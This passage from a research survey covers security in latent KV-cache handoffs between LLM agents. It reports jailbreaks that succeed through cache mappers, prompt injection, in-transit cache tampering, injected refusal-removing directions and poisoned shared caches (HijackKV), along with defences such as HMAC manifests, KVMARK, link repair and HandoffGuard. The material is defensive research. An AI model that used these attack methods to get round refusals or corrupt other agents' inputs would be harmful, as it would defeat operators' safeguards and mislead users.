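The defended model kept some protection in every setting, following fewer injections than the undefended model did through the same mapper, by 1.3 to 17.9 points on AlpacaFarm and 5.0 to 11.4 points on TaskTracker. Losing the defence explains only part of the rise, because the handoff also made the undefended model more likely to follow AlpacaFarm injections through six of the eight mappers. The subagent alone follows 42.7% of these injections, so its cache may pass on some of that tendency.

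The MLP mapper fitted on chat seems to be an exception, at 1.9% on AlpacaFarm, but the receiver refused the whole request on 46–69% of the prompts in one group of attack variants. The same mapper also gave the worst TaskTracker result for the defended model.

The native figure of 0.4% applies only to fixed attack wordings. When Chen and colleagues used GCG to optimise injections against the same model, 20.7% succeeded, compared with 87.0% against the undefended model. The defence is therefore weaker against optimised attacks than against fixed ones, even when the model reads everything itself.

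A more important limitation is that the baseline is native inference, in which the main agent reads the web page itself. That is a natural alternative when a service switches models during a session, but for delegation the usual alternative is a subagent that writes a summary. An undefended subagent might follow the injection and put the result in its summary, or it might leave the planted instruction out. Without a test of such a subagent, we can't tell how much worse the latent handoff is than the text handoff it would replace.

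The subagent also encoded the whole prompt, including the user's trusted instruction. In principle, the main agent could encode the instruction itself and receive only the web page as a mapped cache, but none of the published mappers supports this. Baser and colleagues expect that this division would not restore the defence, because the control suggests that the main agent must encode the untrusted data itself. A mapper fitted to Meta-SecAlign-8B might preserve more of the protection, though the control gives reason to doubt that too. The tests covered only written answers, not whether the main agent would use a tool to carry out a planted instruction, which is the greater danger in a coding assistant.

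### Other model families and smaller receivers

Baser and colleagues also tested their three cross-family pairs with the attacks that need no optimisation. Switching raised the HarmBench attack success rate significantly in all six settings, by up to 33.8 points. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Llama-3.1-8B as receiver, the role-play template succeeded on 87.4% of requests, compared with 14.5% natively.

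With a de-aligned sender, StrongREJECT ASR rose significantly in all six settings, by 12.1 to 77.3 points. HarmBench ASR did not change significantly in two of them, the web-text mappers into Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-14B. With the mapper into Qwen3-4B, ASR rose by 21.7 points on StrongREJECT but by 1.7 on HarmBench, so an operator who tested that handoff only on HarmBench would have missed the attack.

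A de-aligned sender again succeeded in all 24 settings when the three original pairs were reversed, as happens when a service moves a conversation to a cheaper model. It raised the HarmBench attack success rate by 20.8 to 59.2 points. The reversed tests did not include switching or optimised suffixes.

One reversed result also helps to rule out the simple explanation that template attacks work on the receiver only because the sender is vulnerable to them. With the Llama SwaT mapper fitted on chat, role-play succeeded on 89.9% of requests. The receiver, the smaller Llama model, natively complied with only 7.5%, and the sender, Llama-3.1-8B, natively complied with 14.5% in the cross-family test. Neither model was very vulnerable to the template alone, so most of the vulnerability must come from the handoff.

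### Effects of the fitting data

The text used to fit a mapper affects some attacks more than others. Mappers fitted on web text and on chat can be compared in 12 matched pairs, one for each combination of family and mapper type. The chat mapper gave the larger gain in 10 of the 12 pairs for both templates and switching. It did so in only six pairs for de-aligned senders and seven for optimised suffixes, about what one would expect if the choice of text made no difference.

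Baser and colleagues checked whether the chat mappers were more vulnerable only because some of them were larger. They refitted the Qwen ridge mapper with the same number of sender layers for both kinds of text and measured the attack success rate of the role-play template.

| Sender layers per receiver layer | Web text: ASR (%) | Chat: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7 | 74.8 |
| 16 | 54.1 | 81.8 |

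Fitting on chat instead of web text raised ASR by 25 to 28 points at both layer counts, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 4 to 7 points. The main experiment gave 54.7% for what appears to be the same eight-layer web-text configuration, so differences of about 5 points mean little, but the effect of the fitting text is much larger.

The cause is less clear. Ordinary chat data mostly show an assistant doing what it is asked, which may favour the features that lead to compliance. Alternatively, a mapper fitted on conversations may reproduce the template's instructions more faithfully, and so make the template work better.

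The Ministral results complicate both explanations. For three of Ministral's four mapper types, fitting the mapper on chat data lowered the ASR of de-aligned senders and optimised suffixes. Ministral's chat format adds a default system prompt, so every chat example used to fit the mapper included it. The prompt may have helped preserve the receiver's normal behaviour, but the experiments do not separate its effect from those of the model family's other features.

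Choosing the fitting text by accuracy would not necessarily protect an operator. For one Qwen pair, Heo and colleagues found that replacing educational web text with Wikipedia made no clear difference to accuracy, while replacing it with coding instructions lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. They did not measure refusals. In the attack tests, the two Qwen ridge mappers scored within 2 points of each other on both MMLU and GSM8K, but the largest template gain was 28.3 points with the web-text mapper and 55.3 with the chat mapper.

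## Tampering with messages in transit, and authenticating them

The attacks described so far reach the receiver through the request, the sender or the link. An attacker on the path between agents can instead change an honest sender's hidden states or KV cache after the sender computes them and before the receiver gets them. The attacker can add a chosen vector to the cache, rescale the cache, replace it with another, or resend an old cache in answer to a new request.

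The studies in this section count wrong answers and, in some cases, corrupted code. None measures harmful compliance. Earlier attacks on caches had similar aims. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HistorySwap, which overwrites part of a cache with one computed from text on another topic, and CacheTrap, which flips bits in stored values to cause a misclassification chosen by the attacker.

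The closest evidence on harmful compliance comes from Baser and colleagues' tests with de-aligned senders. An attacker who could intercept messages and had a de-aligned copy of the sender could run the same request through the copy and replace the sender's cache with the copy's. The receiver would then get the same input as in those tests, where the attack success rate rose in every setting. Nobody has tested this replacement in transit.

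### Replaying an attack without its text

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can capture the effect of malicious text as a vector and reproduce that effect in a run that contains no such text. They used LatentMAS with four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge), all running Qwen3-4B.

They ran each problem twice, once normally and once with malicious text aimed at one agent, and kept the problems that the system solved only in the clean run. At a chosen layer, they subtracted the clean states from the attacked ones and combined the differences into a single direction d. In later clean runs they added this direction to the same place:

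z ← z + α d

Here z is either an agent's own hidden state or the keys and values it hands to the next agent, and α sets the strength. They computed d in three ways: as the average difference, as the main axis along which the differences vary (PCA), and by training it to make wrong answers more likely than right ones. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, where the clean system scored 87.0% and the malicious text itself lowered the score to between 21.3% and 35.0%.

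| Where the direction was added | Average difference (%) | PCA (%) | Trained direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's hidden state | 90.3 | 69.3 | 29.2 |
| Critic's hidden state | 92.0 | 86.7 | 25.7 |
| Refiner's hidden state | 91.2 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| Cache from planner to critic | 61.1 | 43.4 | 13.3 |
| Cache from critic to refiner | 88.5 | 48.7 | 2.7 |
| Cache from refiner to judge | 37.2 | 49.6 | 19.5 |

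With the two simpler methods, changing the cache passed to the receiver usually did much more damage than changing a local hidden state. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the cache entering the receiver's attention directly, without first becoming text that the receiver could reinterpret or correct. With PCA, changing both keys and values cut accuracy to an average of 47.2%, changing only the keys cut it to 65.5%, and changing only the values had almost no effect.

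The pattern is less clear with trained directions, which did severe damage in both places. Accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, fell to 3.1% when the researchers added a trained direction to the refiner's hidden state and to 46.3% when they added it to the refiner's outgoing cache. An attacker who can train a direction may therefore not need access to the handoff.

Adding any large vector to a cache might cause errors, so the researchers repeated the PCA tests with random directions of the same strength in the same places. When they changed both keys and values, random directions left accuracy at 87.9%, 90.4% and 72.3% on the three handoffs, compared with 43.4%, 48.7% and 49.6% for the extracted directions. Directions computed from ordinary variation between clean runs, or from the system's natural mistakes, also did much less damage than the extracted ones. Most attacked runs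 still produced well-formed answers. In one problem about a calorie limit, the clean system answered 48 grams. Both the malicious text and the extracted direction led it to assume that servings must be whole, and it answered 0 grams.

The table shows the strongest setting found for each place. Across all valid PCA settings on GSM8K that changed both keys and values, median accuracy was 81.0%, so a typical choice of layer and strength did little harm. But the strongest settings carried over to new problems, where the directions added to handoffs kept 92% of their effect without retuning.

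Wang and colleagues excluded jailbreaks from their study, but their average-difference method closely resembles the calculation that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. An attacker could therefore plausibly use the method to remove refusals from a cache in transit.

### Specialists that lie in their caches

In Brito and Baquero's system, several specialists each hold part of the evidence, so the coordinator can't easily check one against another. Brito and Baquero compromised one specialist per question on 65 questions from HiddenBench, a test of reasoning from divided evidence. In the text version, the coordinator saw only the specialists' written statements. The table gives the paper's exact-match scores as numbers of correct answers.

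| What the compromised specialist did | Latent: correct of 65 | Text: correct of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 21 | 15 |
| Argued for a chosen wrong answer | 15 | 21 |
| Replaced its states with random values | 0 | 19 |
| Multiplied its states by eight | 0 | 20 |
| Reversed the sign of its states | 23 | 18 |

The last three attacks changed only the cache entries from the specialist's five silent reasoning steps, not those from its prompt. Two of them still eliminated every correct answer, even though the other specialists were honest.

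The text system gave more correct answers under every attack than without one, probably by chance, since there were so few questions. The text attacks were also only rough equivalents of the latent ones, because a written message has no magnitude to multiply by eight. The comparison therefore shows that the latent channel can fail in a way that text cannot, but not that text would withstand skilled deception. The specialist that argued for a wrong answer got the latent system to choose that answer on 27 of 65 questions. The number of correct answers fell by six, which was not statistically significant.

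The damage from random values depended on their size. When Brito and Baquero kept the altered keys at normal magnitude, random directions left 23 correct answers. An attacker could do more damage at normal magnitude by using gradients through the coordinator to optimise the changes for each question, which left only 5 correct. Changes optimised for a different question left 16, and a single change optimised for all questions left 23. In these tests, severe damage required either abnormal magnitudes or white-box access for every question.

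Larger tests gave similar results. On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, random corruption cut Qwen3-4B's exact-match accuracy from 44.8% to zero. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell less, from 52.3% to about 36%, but multiplying the states by eight made both models fail.

### Poisoned caches that a server computes itself

An attacker can also corrupt a cache without accessing it directly, if a server reuses caches between users. Ordinary reuse is safe from this because the server reuses a token's keys and values only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Keys and values depend on all the text before the token, so the reused ones match what the server would have computed afresh. Some newer systems save more time by reusing a passage's cache wherever the passage appears, even after different text. Zhang and colleagues name LMCache as a commercial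 platform that does this.

Their attack, HijackKV, exploits the mismatch. The attacker picks a passage that other users will probably include in their prompts, such as a company's FAQ, and submits it after an optimised string of tokens. The server computes the passage's cache with that string preceding the passage, then stores the cache. When another user submits the same passage with a question, the server reuses the stored cache, and the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The victim's prompt contains no malicious text, and the attacker never has access to the cache store.

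The attacker optimises the string with GCG on a local copy of the model. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, the attack changed the model's answer about 94% of the time and produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. In a separate comparison, the optimised string produced the chosen answer every time, while plain misinformation in its place did so 23.5% of the time. On a code-writing task, the attack corrupted 95.5% of the programs. An attacker without a copy of the target model has to optimise on a different one. Strings optimised on Llama-3.1-8B changed Llama-3.3-70B's answer about 75% of the time and produced the chosen answer about 37% of the time.

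Systems of this kind often recompute part of a reused cache to recover accuracy. This also weakens the attack, but recomputing more tokens reduces the time saved by reusing the cache. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 85–94% of the time when the system recomputed 10% of the reused tokens, depending on how it chose them, and 31–49% of the time when it recomputed 50%.

Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, attack systems that store the caches of past reasoning and retrieve them for similar questions. Through the ordinary chat interface, the attacker leads the model to write a misleading chain of reasoning, followed by a harmless-looking response. The system discards the misleading part and keeps the response, whose cache still carries its influence. If R₁ is the discarded reasoning and R₂ the stored response, what remains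 is the difference between two caches of the same words:

Δ = C(R₂, computed after R₁) − C(R₂, computed alone)

The attack succeeded up to 79% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's exact question, and 16–46% of the time on related questions. It was tested on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted as successful if the model picked the attacker's chosen wrong option in a science test or produced a program with the attacker's chosen fault. A prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the stored responses. However, the stored response contains the attacker's wrong answer in words, so someone who knew the subject might spot it.

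### A keyed manifest

Brito and Baquero protect caches in transit with a message authentication code, a standard cryptographic method. The code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for an altered message.

1. The sender's software computes a digest of the cache with the hash function SHA-256. Changing even one bit of the cache gives a different digest.
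2. It puts the digest in a manifest, together with the identities of the specialist, the session and the model, a hash of the written statement, and a description of the tensors that make up the cache.
3. It computes tag = HMAC(k, manifest), where k is the secret key, and sends the manifest and tag with the cache.
4. Before the coordinator uses the cache, its software recomputes the digest and the tag and rejects the cache if either differs.

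The manifest names the session, so an attacker can't reuse a valid cache from an earlier one. It also includes a hash of the statement, which prevents an attacker from pairing one specialist's statement with another's cache.

In a replay of earlier experiments, the check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 tampered ones. The earlier runs had saved descriptions of the caches but not their full contents, so the replay tested only whether the check matched the recorded identities and descriptions. Separate tests on real tensors showed that it also rejects a change to a single value, a reversed sign, a wrong session and a wrong key. A correctly implemented authentication code should achieve perfect scores as long as the key stays secret.

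The operator must also decide what to do after rejecting a cache. On HiddenBench, dropping the specialist that sent it and answering from the others gave 22 correct answers out of 65, about as many as with no attack. Using the specialist's written statement instead gave only 12. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two policies were nearly equal, at 45% and 46%. Under either policy, an attacker on the path can still deprive the coordinator of evidence by corrupting caches, but can no longer choose what replaces it.

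An exact check fails if a server compresses or converts a cache after the sender signs it, because the digest no longer matches. The software that makes the change must therefore check the old tag and issue a new one, so it needs a key and the operator has to trust it. Brito and Baquero did not measure the check's overhead in a production system.

### The KVMARK watermark

Beheshti and Xu put the proof of origin inside the cache itself. Their method, KVMARK, adds a small secret pattern to the keys and values, and they call this watermark fragile because tampering is supposed to break it. The operator holds a master secret, derives a separate key for each agent from that secret and the agent's role, and gives each agent only its own key. In each layer, the key selects 16 of the 128 dimensions in every key and value vector, and generates a pseudorandom sign s, either +1 or −1, for each selected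 entry. The sender's software then adds the sign, scaled by a strength α:

Ṽ = V + α s

To check a cache, the verifier uses the same key to regenerate the signs and multiplies each selected entry by its sign. Since s² = 1,

s Ṽ = s V + α

The s V terms have random signs, so they nearly cancel when averaged over many entries, leaving α. With the wrong key, the α terms cancel too. The verifier turns the result into a score for each layer, averages the scores over layers and over the cached keys and values, and accepts the cache if the average exceeds 0.01.

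Across 1,500 handoffs between Qwen3-4B agents, the verifier accepted every legitimate cache. The lowest score with the right key was 0.291, and the highest with a wrong key was 0.007. In a separate test on shorter caches, 0.4% of wrong keys passed. Including a hash of the user's query in the key cut successful replays from 500 out of 500 to one. The watermark had no clear effect on accuracy, which went from 92.0% to 92.4% on GSM8K and from 71.0% to 69.0% on a medical test.

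The evidence that tampering breaks the watermark is much weaker. Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under every attack in the table below, but by "detection" they mean that the verifier still found the watermark, so under their own rule it would have accepted the altered caches.

| Change to keys and values | Average score | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4 |
| Storage in 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0 |
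| Average-difference attack, strength 1 | 0.306 | 86.8 |
| Average-difference attack, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4 |
| Average-difference attack, strength 4 | 0.287 | 1.0 |
| Strong random noise | 0.036 | 1.0 |

A higher threshold would catch the noise but not the attack adapted from Wang and colleagues. At strength 2, that attack ruins nearly every answer but lowers the score less than harmless 8-bit compression does, so no threshold on the average score could reliably reject the attacked caches and still accept the compressed ones.

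The researchers also scored individual layers, comparing clean and attacked versions of the same caches over 500 samples. When they added noise to the values in 17 of the 36 layers, scores fell in exactly those 17. But a verifier that receives a single cache has no clean copy to compare it with, so it would need to know each layer's normal range to detect a drop.

KVMARK is therefore better at identifying who produced a cache than at showing that nobody has edited it. It can also catch a compromised agent that discards its input. In a chain of agents, each one adds to the cache it received, so the planner's watermark should remain at the end. When the critic replaced its input with its own content, the verifier found the planner's watermark in only 3 of 500 caches, compared with all 500 in normal runs. This check would not catch a critic that kept the planner's cache and added malicious content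 to it.

KVMARK adds considerable delay. For a cache of only 14 tokens, embedding the watermark took about 224 milliseconds and checking it about 154. Beheshti and Xu say both times grow linearly with length, which implies roughly 27 seconds per handoff for 1,000 tokens. They attribute most of the delay to unoptimised Python code and expect the code to run much faster in batches on a graphics processor. KVMARK also requires all agents to share one architecture, and methods that drop tokens from the cache would cause false alarms.

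For tampering in transit, the keyed manifest has the stronger evidence, since it rejects any change at all.

### Authentic messages can still be unsafe

Both defences check where a cache came from, and the manifest also checks that it has not changed, but neither checks what the cache will make the receiver do.

Suppose an operator downloads a planner model without realising that someone has removed its refusals. The operator's software gives the planner a key. A user sends a harmful request, the planner computes its cache, and the software adds the watermark and signs the manifest. The identity, session, model name and digest are correct on arrival, and the watermark score is normal. The coordinator accepts the cache because nobody has tampered with it, and may then answer the request, as receivers often did in Baser and colleagues' tests.

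The checks also fail to detect a poisoned link. If the operator checks the cache before the link converts it, an honest sender's cache passes, and the link then weakens the receiver's refusals. If the operator signs and watermarks the cache after conversion, the checks confirm only that the receiver got what the poisoned link produced.

The poisoned caches in the reuse attacks are also authentic, because the operator's own server computed them from real requests. A manifest tied to one session would stop the server from using them for another user, but it would also end the sharing that makes reuse worthwhile. Less sharing would be lost if the manifest instead included a hash of all the text before the stored passage and the server required that hash to match. This is effectively a return to ordinary prefix reuse, which Zhang and colleagues consider secure.

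An operator could extend the manifest with digests of the sender's and link's weights. This would reveal an unapproved checkpoint or a replaced link, unless a compromised machine with a valid key signed false digests. Remote attestation, in which hardware certifies the software a machine is running, might prevent this, but Brito and Baquero do not study it. Even a correct digest only identifies the weights, so the operator still has to test whether the receiver refuses harmful requests when it works from the caches those weights produce.

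## Repairing links and correcting incoming states

Signatures and digests can identify the sender and link behind a cache, but they don't make the receiver refuse. To restore refusal, Huzaifa and colleagues retrain a compromised soft-token link, while Baser and colleagues either refit the mapper or correct the mapped cache just before the receiver uses it. None of these methods changes the receiver's weights.

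### Retraining a compromised link

The repair uses the same reinforcement learning as the reward-guided attack, with the reward for compliance turned into a penalty. It starts from the attacked link and alternates between harmful requests and mathematics problems. An answer y to a harmful request q earns

R_safe = [−C(y) − J(q, y) + S(y)] · g(y)

J is the StrongREJECT evaluator's rating, from 0 to 1, of how fully the answer complies. C is 0 if the answer opens with a common refusal phrase and 1 otherwise. S is the share of letters in Latin script, and g shrinks the reward for very short answers.

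A refusal of reasonable length in English therefore gets a reward of about 1, and a fully compliant answer about −1. An answer that opens with a refusal and then complies gets about 0, so the link can't get the full reward by changing only the first few words. However, a harmless answer without a refusal phrase, such as one that steers the user to safer information, also gets about 0, so the training rewards flat refusals more than other safe replies.

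For a mathematics problem the reward is

R_util = [3U(q, y) + S(y)] · g(y)

where U is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.3 for a wrong answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The attack used a judge model's opinion of the solution here, while the repair checks it against the reference answer.

The operator needs the receiver's weights, as the attacker does, but does not need a clean copy of the link or knowledge of how the attacker changed it. Huzaifa and colleagues applied the same procedure to links from all three of their attacks.

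| System and attack | Harmful compliance, attacked → repaired | MATH500 (%), attacked → repaired | GPQA-Diamond (%), attacked → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent, poisoned data | 49.2 → 5.8 | 63.9 → 64.5 | 31.7 → 25.6 |
| Two-agent, supervised | 78.3 → 1.4 | 18.4 → 56.3 | 30.2 → 29.1 |
| Two-agent, reward-guided | 81.3 → 9.5 | 63.7 → 59.3 | 25.1 → 29.1 |
| Sequential, poisoned data | 55.9 → 6.4 | 44.1 → 67.7 | 32.2 → 32.7 |
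| Sequential, supervised | 67.0 → 1.2 | 25.7 → 60.1 | 24.1 → 28.1 |
| Sequential, reward-guided | 53.6 → 11.4 | 68.7 → 63.3 | 28.1 → 29.1 |
| Mixture, poisoned data | 69.6 → 1.5 | 32.0 → 79.6 | 33.7 → 44.7 |
| Mixture, supervised | 81.6 → 3.1 | 47.9 → 78.6 | 31.2 → 39.2 |
| Mixture, reward-guided | 95.9 → 2.5 | 80.6 → 77.4 | 47.7 → 45.2 |
| Mean | 70.3 → 4.8 | 49.4 → 67.4 | 31.6 → 33.6 |

Every repaired link was safer than the clean link in the same system (clean links averaged 27.9), so the repair reversed the loss of safety from ordinary mathematics training as well as from the attack. Mathematics accuracy returned to the clean links' average of 67.2%, and science accuracy stayed slightly below their average of 36.4%.

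The repaired average is also below the 6.7 that the same systems scored when they communicated in text, but only because of the mixture system, which averaged 2.4 with repaired links and 12.5 with text. The other two systems were slightly less safe with repaired links than with text, scoring 5.6 against 4.4 and 6.3 against 3.2.

Links from the reward-guided attack were the hardest to repair. After repair, their average score was still 7.8, compared with 1.9 for links from the supervised attack. They were also the only links whose mathematics accuracy fell during repair, by 3 to 5 points. The reward-guided attack had preserved that accuracy, so the repair had little to restore.

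### Doubts about the repair results

The harmful requests used for the repair came from AdvBench, which is also one of the four test sets. The attacks were trained on requests from a separate dataset, which avoided this overlap. The repaired links do score best on AdvBench, at 2.1 or less in every system.

This overlap does not explain the result, though, because the mean still falls from 71.3 to 6.2 when AdvBench is excluded. StrongREJECT is not fully independent either, because its evaluator supplied part of the reward. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench alone, where training used neither the requests nor the judge, the repaired links average 5.1. Training also drew at most 300 harmful requests, so it could not have covered all 520 in AdvBench.

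More seriously, Huzaifa and colleagues report no test of whether the repaired systems refuse safe requests. All the benign training problems were mathematics, so the repair never rewarded the system for answering an ordinary question about chemistry, medicine or the law. The paper also uses one prompt format for mathematics and another for harmful requests, so a link could score well by learning to refuse anything in the second format. The science results show that the repaired systems do not refuse everything outside mathematics, but graduate-level physics questions seldom sound dangerous. XSTest, which consists of safe questions that resemble harmful ones, would be a much better check.

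They also do not report a renewed attack on a repaired link. The reward-guided attack succeeded even when it started from untrained links, so a safe starting point gave little protection. An attacker who keeps access to the link could probably reverse the repair with the same method that compromised it. The repair is therefore useful only after the operator has removed the attacker's access.

It is also unclear which part of the training makes the links safer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone had already produced safer links than supervised training, so some of the improvement may come from the rewards for correct answers. Running the repair without the safety reward would settle this.

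The same finding suggests that an operator who suspects a link has been compromised could discard it instead of repairing it, and train a new one by reinforcement learning with both rewards. This would avoid any hidden behaviour left over from the attack, such as a response to a trigger that the repair did not include. Nobody has tested this approach, or tested the repair on a link with a backdoor.

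### Adding refusals to the mapper's fitting text

The operator can change a ridge mapper, which has no reward to adjust, by choosing the text used to fit it. Because chat and web text produce mappers with different weaknesses, Baser and colleagues tried adding refusals. They refitted the Qwen ridge mapper on 300 or 500 passages of web text and 500 conversations that each pair a request from HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, with a refusal. The least-squares fit then has to reproduce the receiver's keys and values on refusals as well as on ordinary prose.

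With a de-aligned sender, this lowered ASR from 51.6% to about 32% on 283 requests from the same two benchmarks. The receiver's native rate was 20.5%, so the change removed about 60% of the increase caused by the sender. Perplexity on other web text rose only slightly, from 8.36 to at most 8.48.

ASR remained about 12 points above native, which Baser and colleagues attribute to the de-aligned sender's cache already carrying a readiness to comply. The result may overstate how well the method works, because the fitting conversations and the test requests came from the same benchmarks. It also covers only one mapper and one pair of models.

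### VReparo

VReparo, the correction that Lin and colleagues designed for direct cache reuse between variants of one model, acts after the mapper. For each head in each layer, it adjusts the incoming value vectors v with an affine map,

v → A v + b

where A is a matrix, b is a constant vector, and the fit keeps A close to the identity, so that most of v passes through unchanged. The fit pulls the incoming values towards the ones the receiver would compute for the same text. A strength setting controls how far the correction goes, and a rule chooses it by checking that the receiver does not refuse too many safe XSTest prompts. VReparo needs only a cache of the receiver's shape, so Baser and colleagues could apply it after every type of mapper, using the original code and selection rule.

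The correction worked well when the handoff itself had caused the loss of safety. The role-play template's success rate through the Qwen ridge mapper fitted on web text fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the native 26.4%. The success rate of suffixes optimised before the correction was in place also fell, from 50.0% to 15.0% on 20 requests.

With a de-aligned sender, VReparo left ASR at 26.7–56.2% for Qwen (native rate 18.8%) and at up to 58.8% for Llama (native rate 30.0%). This is probably because the correction is fixed after it learns the typical differences between two models' caches, so it cannot treat a tampered sender's cache differently from an honest sender's. It also does not change the keys, even though they determine which parts of the prompt the receiver attends to.

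An attacker can also optimise through the correction if it is a fixed, differentiable map. Suffixes designed with the correction in place bypassed it on both Qwen and Llama, and on Llama they succeeded for 31–54% of requests.

Baser and colleagues found further problems when using Llama. VReparo reduced prompt injection on AlpacaFarm compared with the undefended model, but increased it on TaskTracker in settings where the handoff alone had lowered it. The selection rule applied no correction to six of the eight backdoored mappers, so an operator who trusted the rule would have deployed those six uncorrected. With the SwaT mapper fitted on web text, the correction cut GSM8K accuracy from 42.8% to 5.6%.

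### HandoffGuard

Baser and colleagues learned from the failures of VReparo and of refitting the mapper, which both try to reproduce the receiver's cache more faithfully but don't train against an attacker. Their own defence, HandoffGuard, trains against one and judges a correction by the receiver's reply rather than by how closely the cache matches.

HandoffGuard sits between the mapper and the receiver. At each layer it takes a token's keys and values from all heads, before the position rotation, and stacks them into one long vector [k; v]. It then adds a correction:

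[k; v] ← [k; v] + r · U GELU(D [k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖])

1. It scales the keys and values to length one.
2. The matrix D compresses them to 64 numbers.
3. GELU, a standard nonlinear function, lets the correction depend on what those numbers are, so that different tokens can get different corrections.
4. The matrix U expands the result back to full size.
5. The factor r, the root-mean-square size of the token's original vector, scales the correction to match.

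The correction at each layer passes through 64 numbers, so it can move a token in at most 64 independent directions (a low-rank correction). U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. The guard also skips the attention sink, a position near the start of the text that later tokens attend to heavily regardless of its content.

The low rank keeps the guard small. For the larger Ministral model, it has about 10 million parameters, compared with about a billion for the mapper. On long prompts, the time it adds is 3.6–8.2% of what the receiver would need to prefill the text itself. Native prefill already restores the receiver's refusals, so a guard that took nearly as long would be pointless.

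Some independent evidence suggests that a small correction can be enough. *AnchorKV* (2026), a paper on choosing which tokens to keep when compressing a cache, took the average difference between a model's keys for harmful and harmless prompts. That single direction separated held-out harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information about harm is therefore easy to read from the keys, but this does not prove that adjusting them will make the model refuse.

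### Training the guard to match native replies

Baser and colleagues first record the reply y* that the receiver gives when it reads a prompt x itself. The guard G then learns to make the receiver predict the same reply from the corrected cache. It minimises the average of

Σ KL( p(· | x, y* so far) ‖ p(· | G(M(S(x + δ))), y* so far) )

over the first 32 tokens of the reply. S is the sender, M the mapper, and δ a possible disturbance to the sender's input. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. At each token, both sides see the same native reply up to that point, so an early mistake does not carry over into later comparisons.

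Take a simplified case in which the receiver can open either with a refusal or with help. Natively it refuses with probability 0.9. If the handoff lowers that to 0.3, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79

A correction that brings the probability back to 0.85 reduces this to about 0.01. A correction that overshoots to 0.99 gives about 0.14, so the objective also penalises too much refusal. On a harmless prompt, the native reply is an ordinary answer, which the guard has to preserve. Limiting the objective to 32 tokens makes sense if safety training works mainly through the opening of an answer.

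The repair of soft-token links had no such target and simply rewarded refusal. *SafeStart* (2026) deals with models that switch off some of their components to run faster. Like HandoffGuard, it tries to restore the original model's level of refusal, not a stricter one.

Baser and colleagues trained the guard on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, 400 ordinary instructions and 200 borderline ones, none of which appeared in the evaluation. They trained two variants. Training for the milder one, p1, alternates between caches from the safety-trained sender and caches from a de-aligned sender. Training for the stronger one, p2, also adds small disturbances to the sender's input embeddings, chosen to push the receiver towards an affirmative reply.

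### Results with a de-aligned sender

The table gives HarmBench ASR except where marked. The researchers trained all the guards with the ridge mapper fitted on web text. The figures without a guard differ slightly from the original attack figures because they refitted that mapper.

| | No guard (%) | p1 (%) | p2 (%) | Receiver alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral 3** | | | | |
| Safety-trained sender | 35.0 | 20.4 | 8.8 | 25.0 |
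| De-aligned sender | 57.1 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| De-aligned sender, StrongREJECT | 47.3 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| **Qwen3** | | | | |
| Safety-trained sender | 20.4 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| De-aligned sender | 60.4 | 23.3 | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| De-aligned sender, StrongREJECT | 30.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| **Llama 3** | | | | |
| Safety-trained sender | 14.2 | 19.6 | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| De-aligned sender | 51.7 | 26.7 | 14.6 | 30.0 |
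| De-aligned sender, StrongREJECT | 16.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 |

With p1, a de-aligned sender raised the HarmBench attack success rate (ASR) to at most 4.5 points above native in any model family, and Llama's ASR ended slightly below native. With p2, ASR fell below native in all three families.

In the Llama row for the safety-trained sender, the handoff had made the receiver safer than it is natively, and p1 raised its ASR from 14.2% to 19.6%, closer to the native 30.0%. A guard that copies native behaviour should do this, though an operator might not want it. Under p2, by contrast, ASR was well below the native rate even with a safety-trained sender, probably because p2 has to push hard towards refusal to overcome the disturbances in training and keeps doing so when there are none.

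These results cover the same de-aligned senders used to train the guards, and Baser and colleagues make no claim about others. They also tested other mappers without retraining the guard. With a mapper fitted to the de-aligned sender itself, p1 held ASR to 27.9% for Ministral and 22.5% for Llama. With CacheBridge, p2 held ASR to 16.2% for Llama but reduced it only from 55.0% to 33.8% for Qwen. Retraining p2 with CacheBridge lowered ASR for Qwen to 19.6%, so an operator who changes mappers should probably retrain the guard.

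The guard has not been tested with SwaT mappers or mappers fitted on chat, where templates and optimised suffixes were most effective. It has also not been tested against repeated switching or backdoored mappers.

### The cost to ordinary use

A useful guard must block attacks while still answering benign prompts, and the two variants differ sharply here. With p1, accuracy mostly improved over the unguarded handoff. GSM8K scores rose from 86.8% to 88.4% for Ministral, from 80.0% to 85.6% for Qwen and from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama. MMLU scores rose by 1.0 points for Ministral and 1.4 for Qwen, but fell by 1.8 for Llama. The objective also targets the native reply to benign prompts, so the guard presumably repairs some of the mapper's ordinary errors. The Qwen and Llama receivers still score well below their native level.

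Refusals of safe prompts tell the two guards apart:

| Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) | Ministral 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 4.4 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| With p1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
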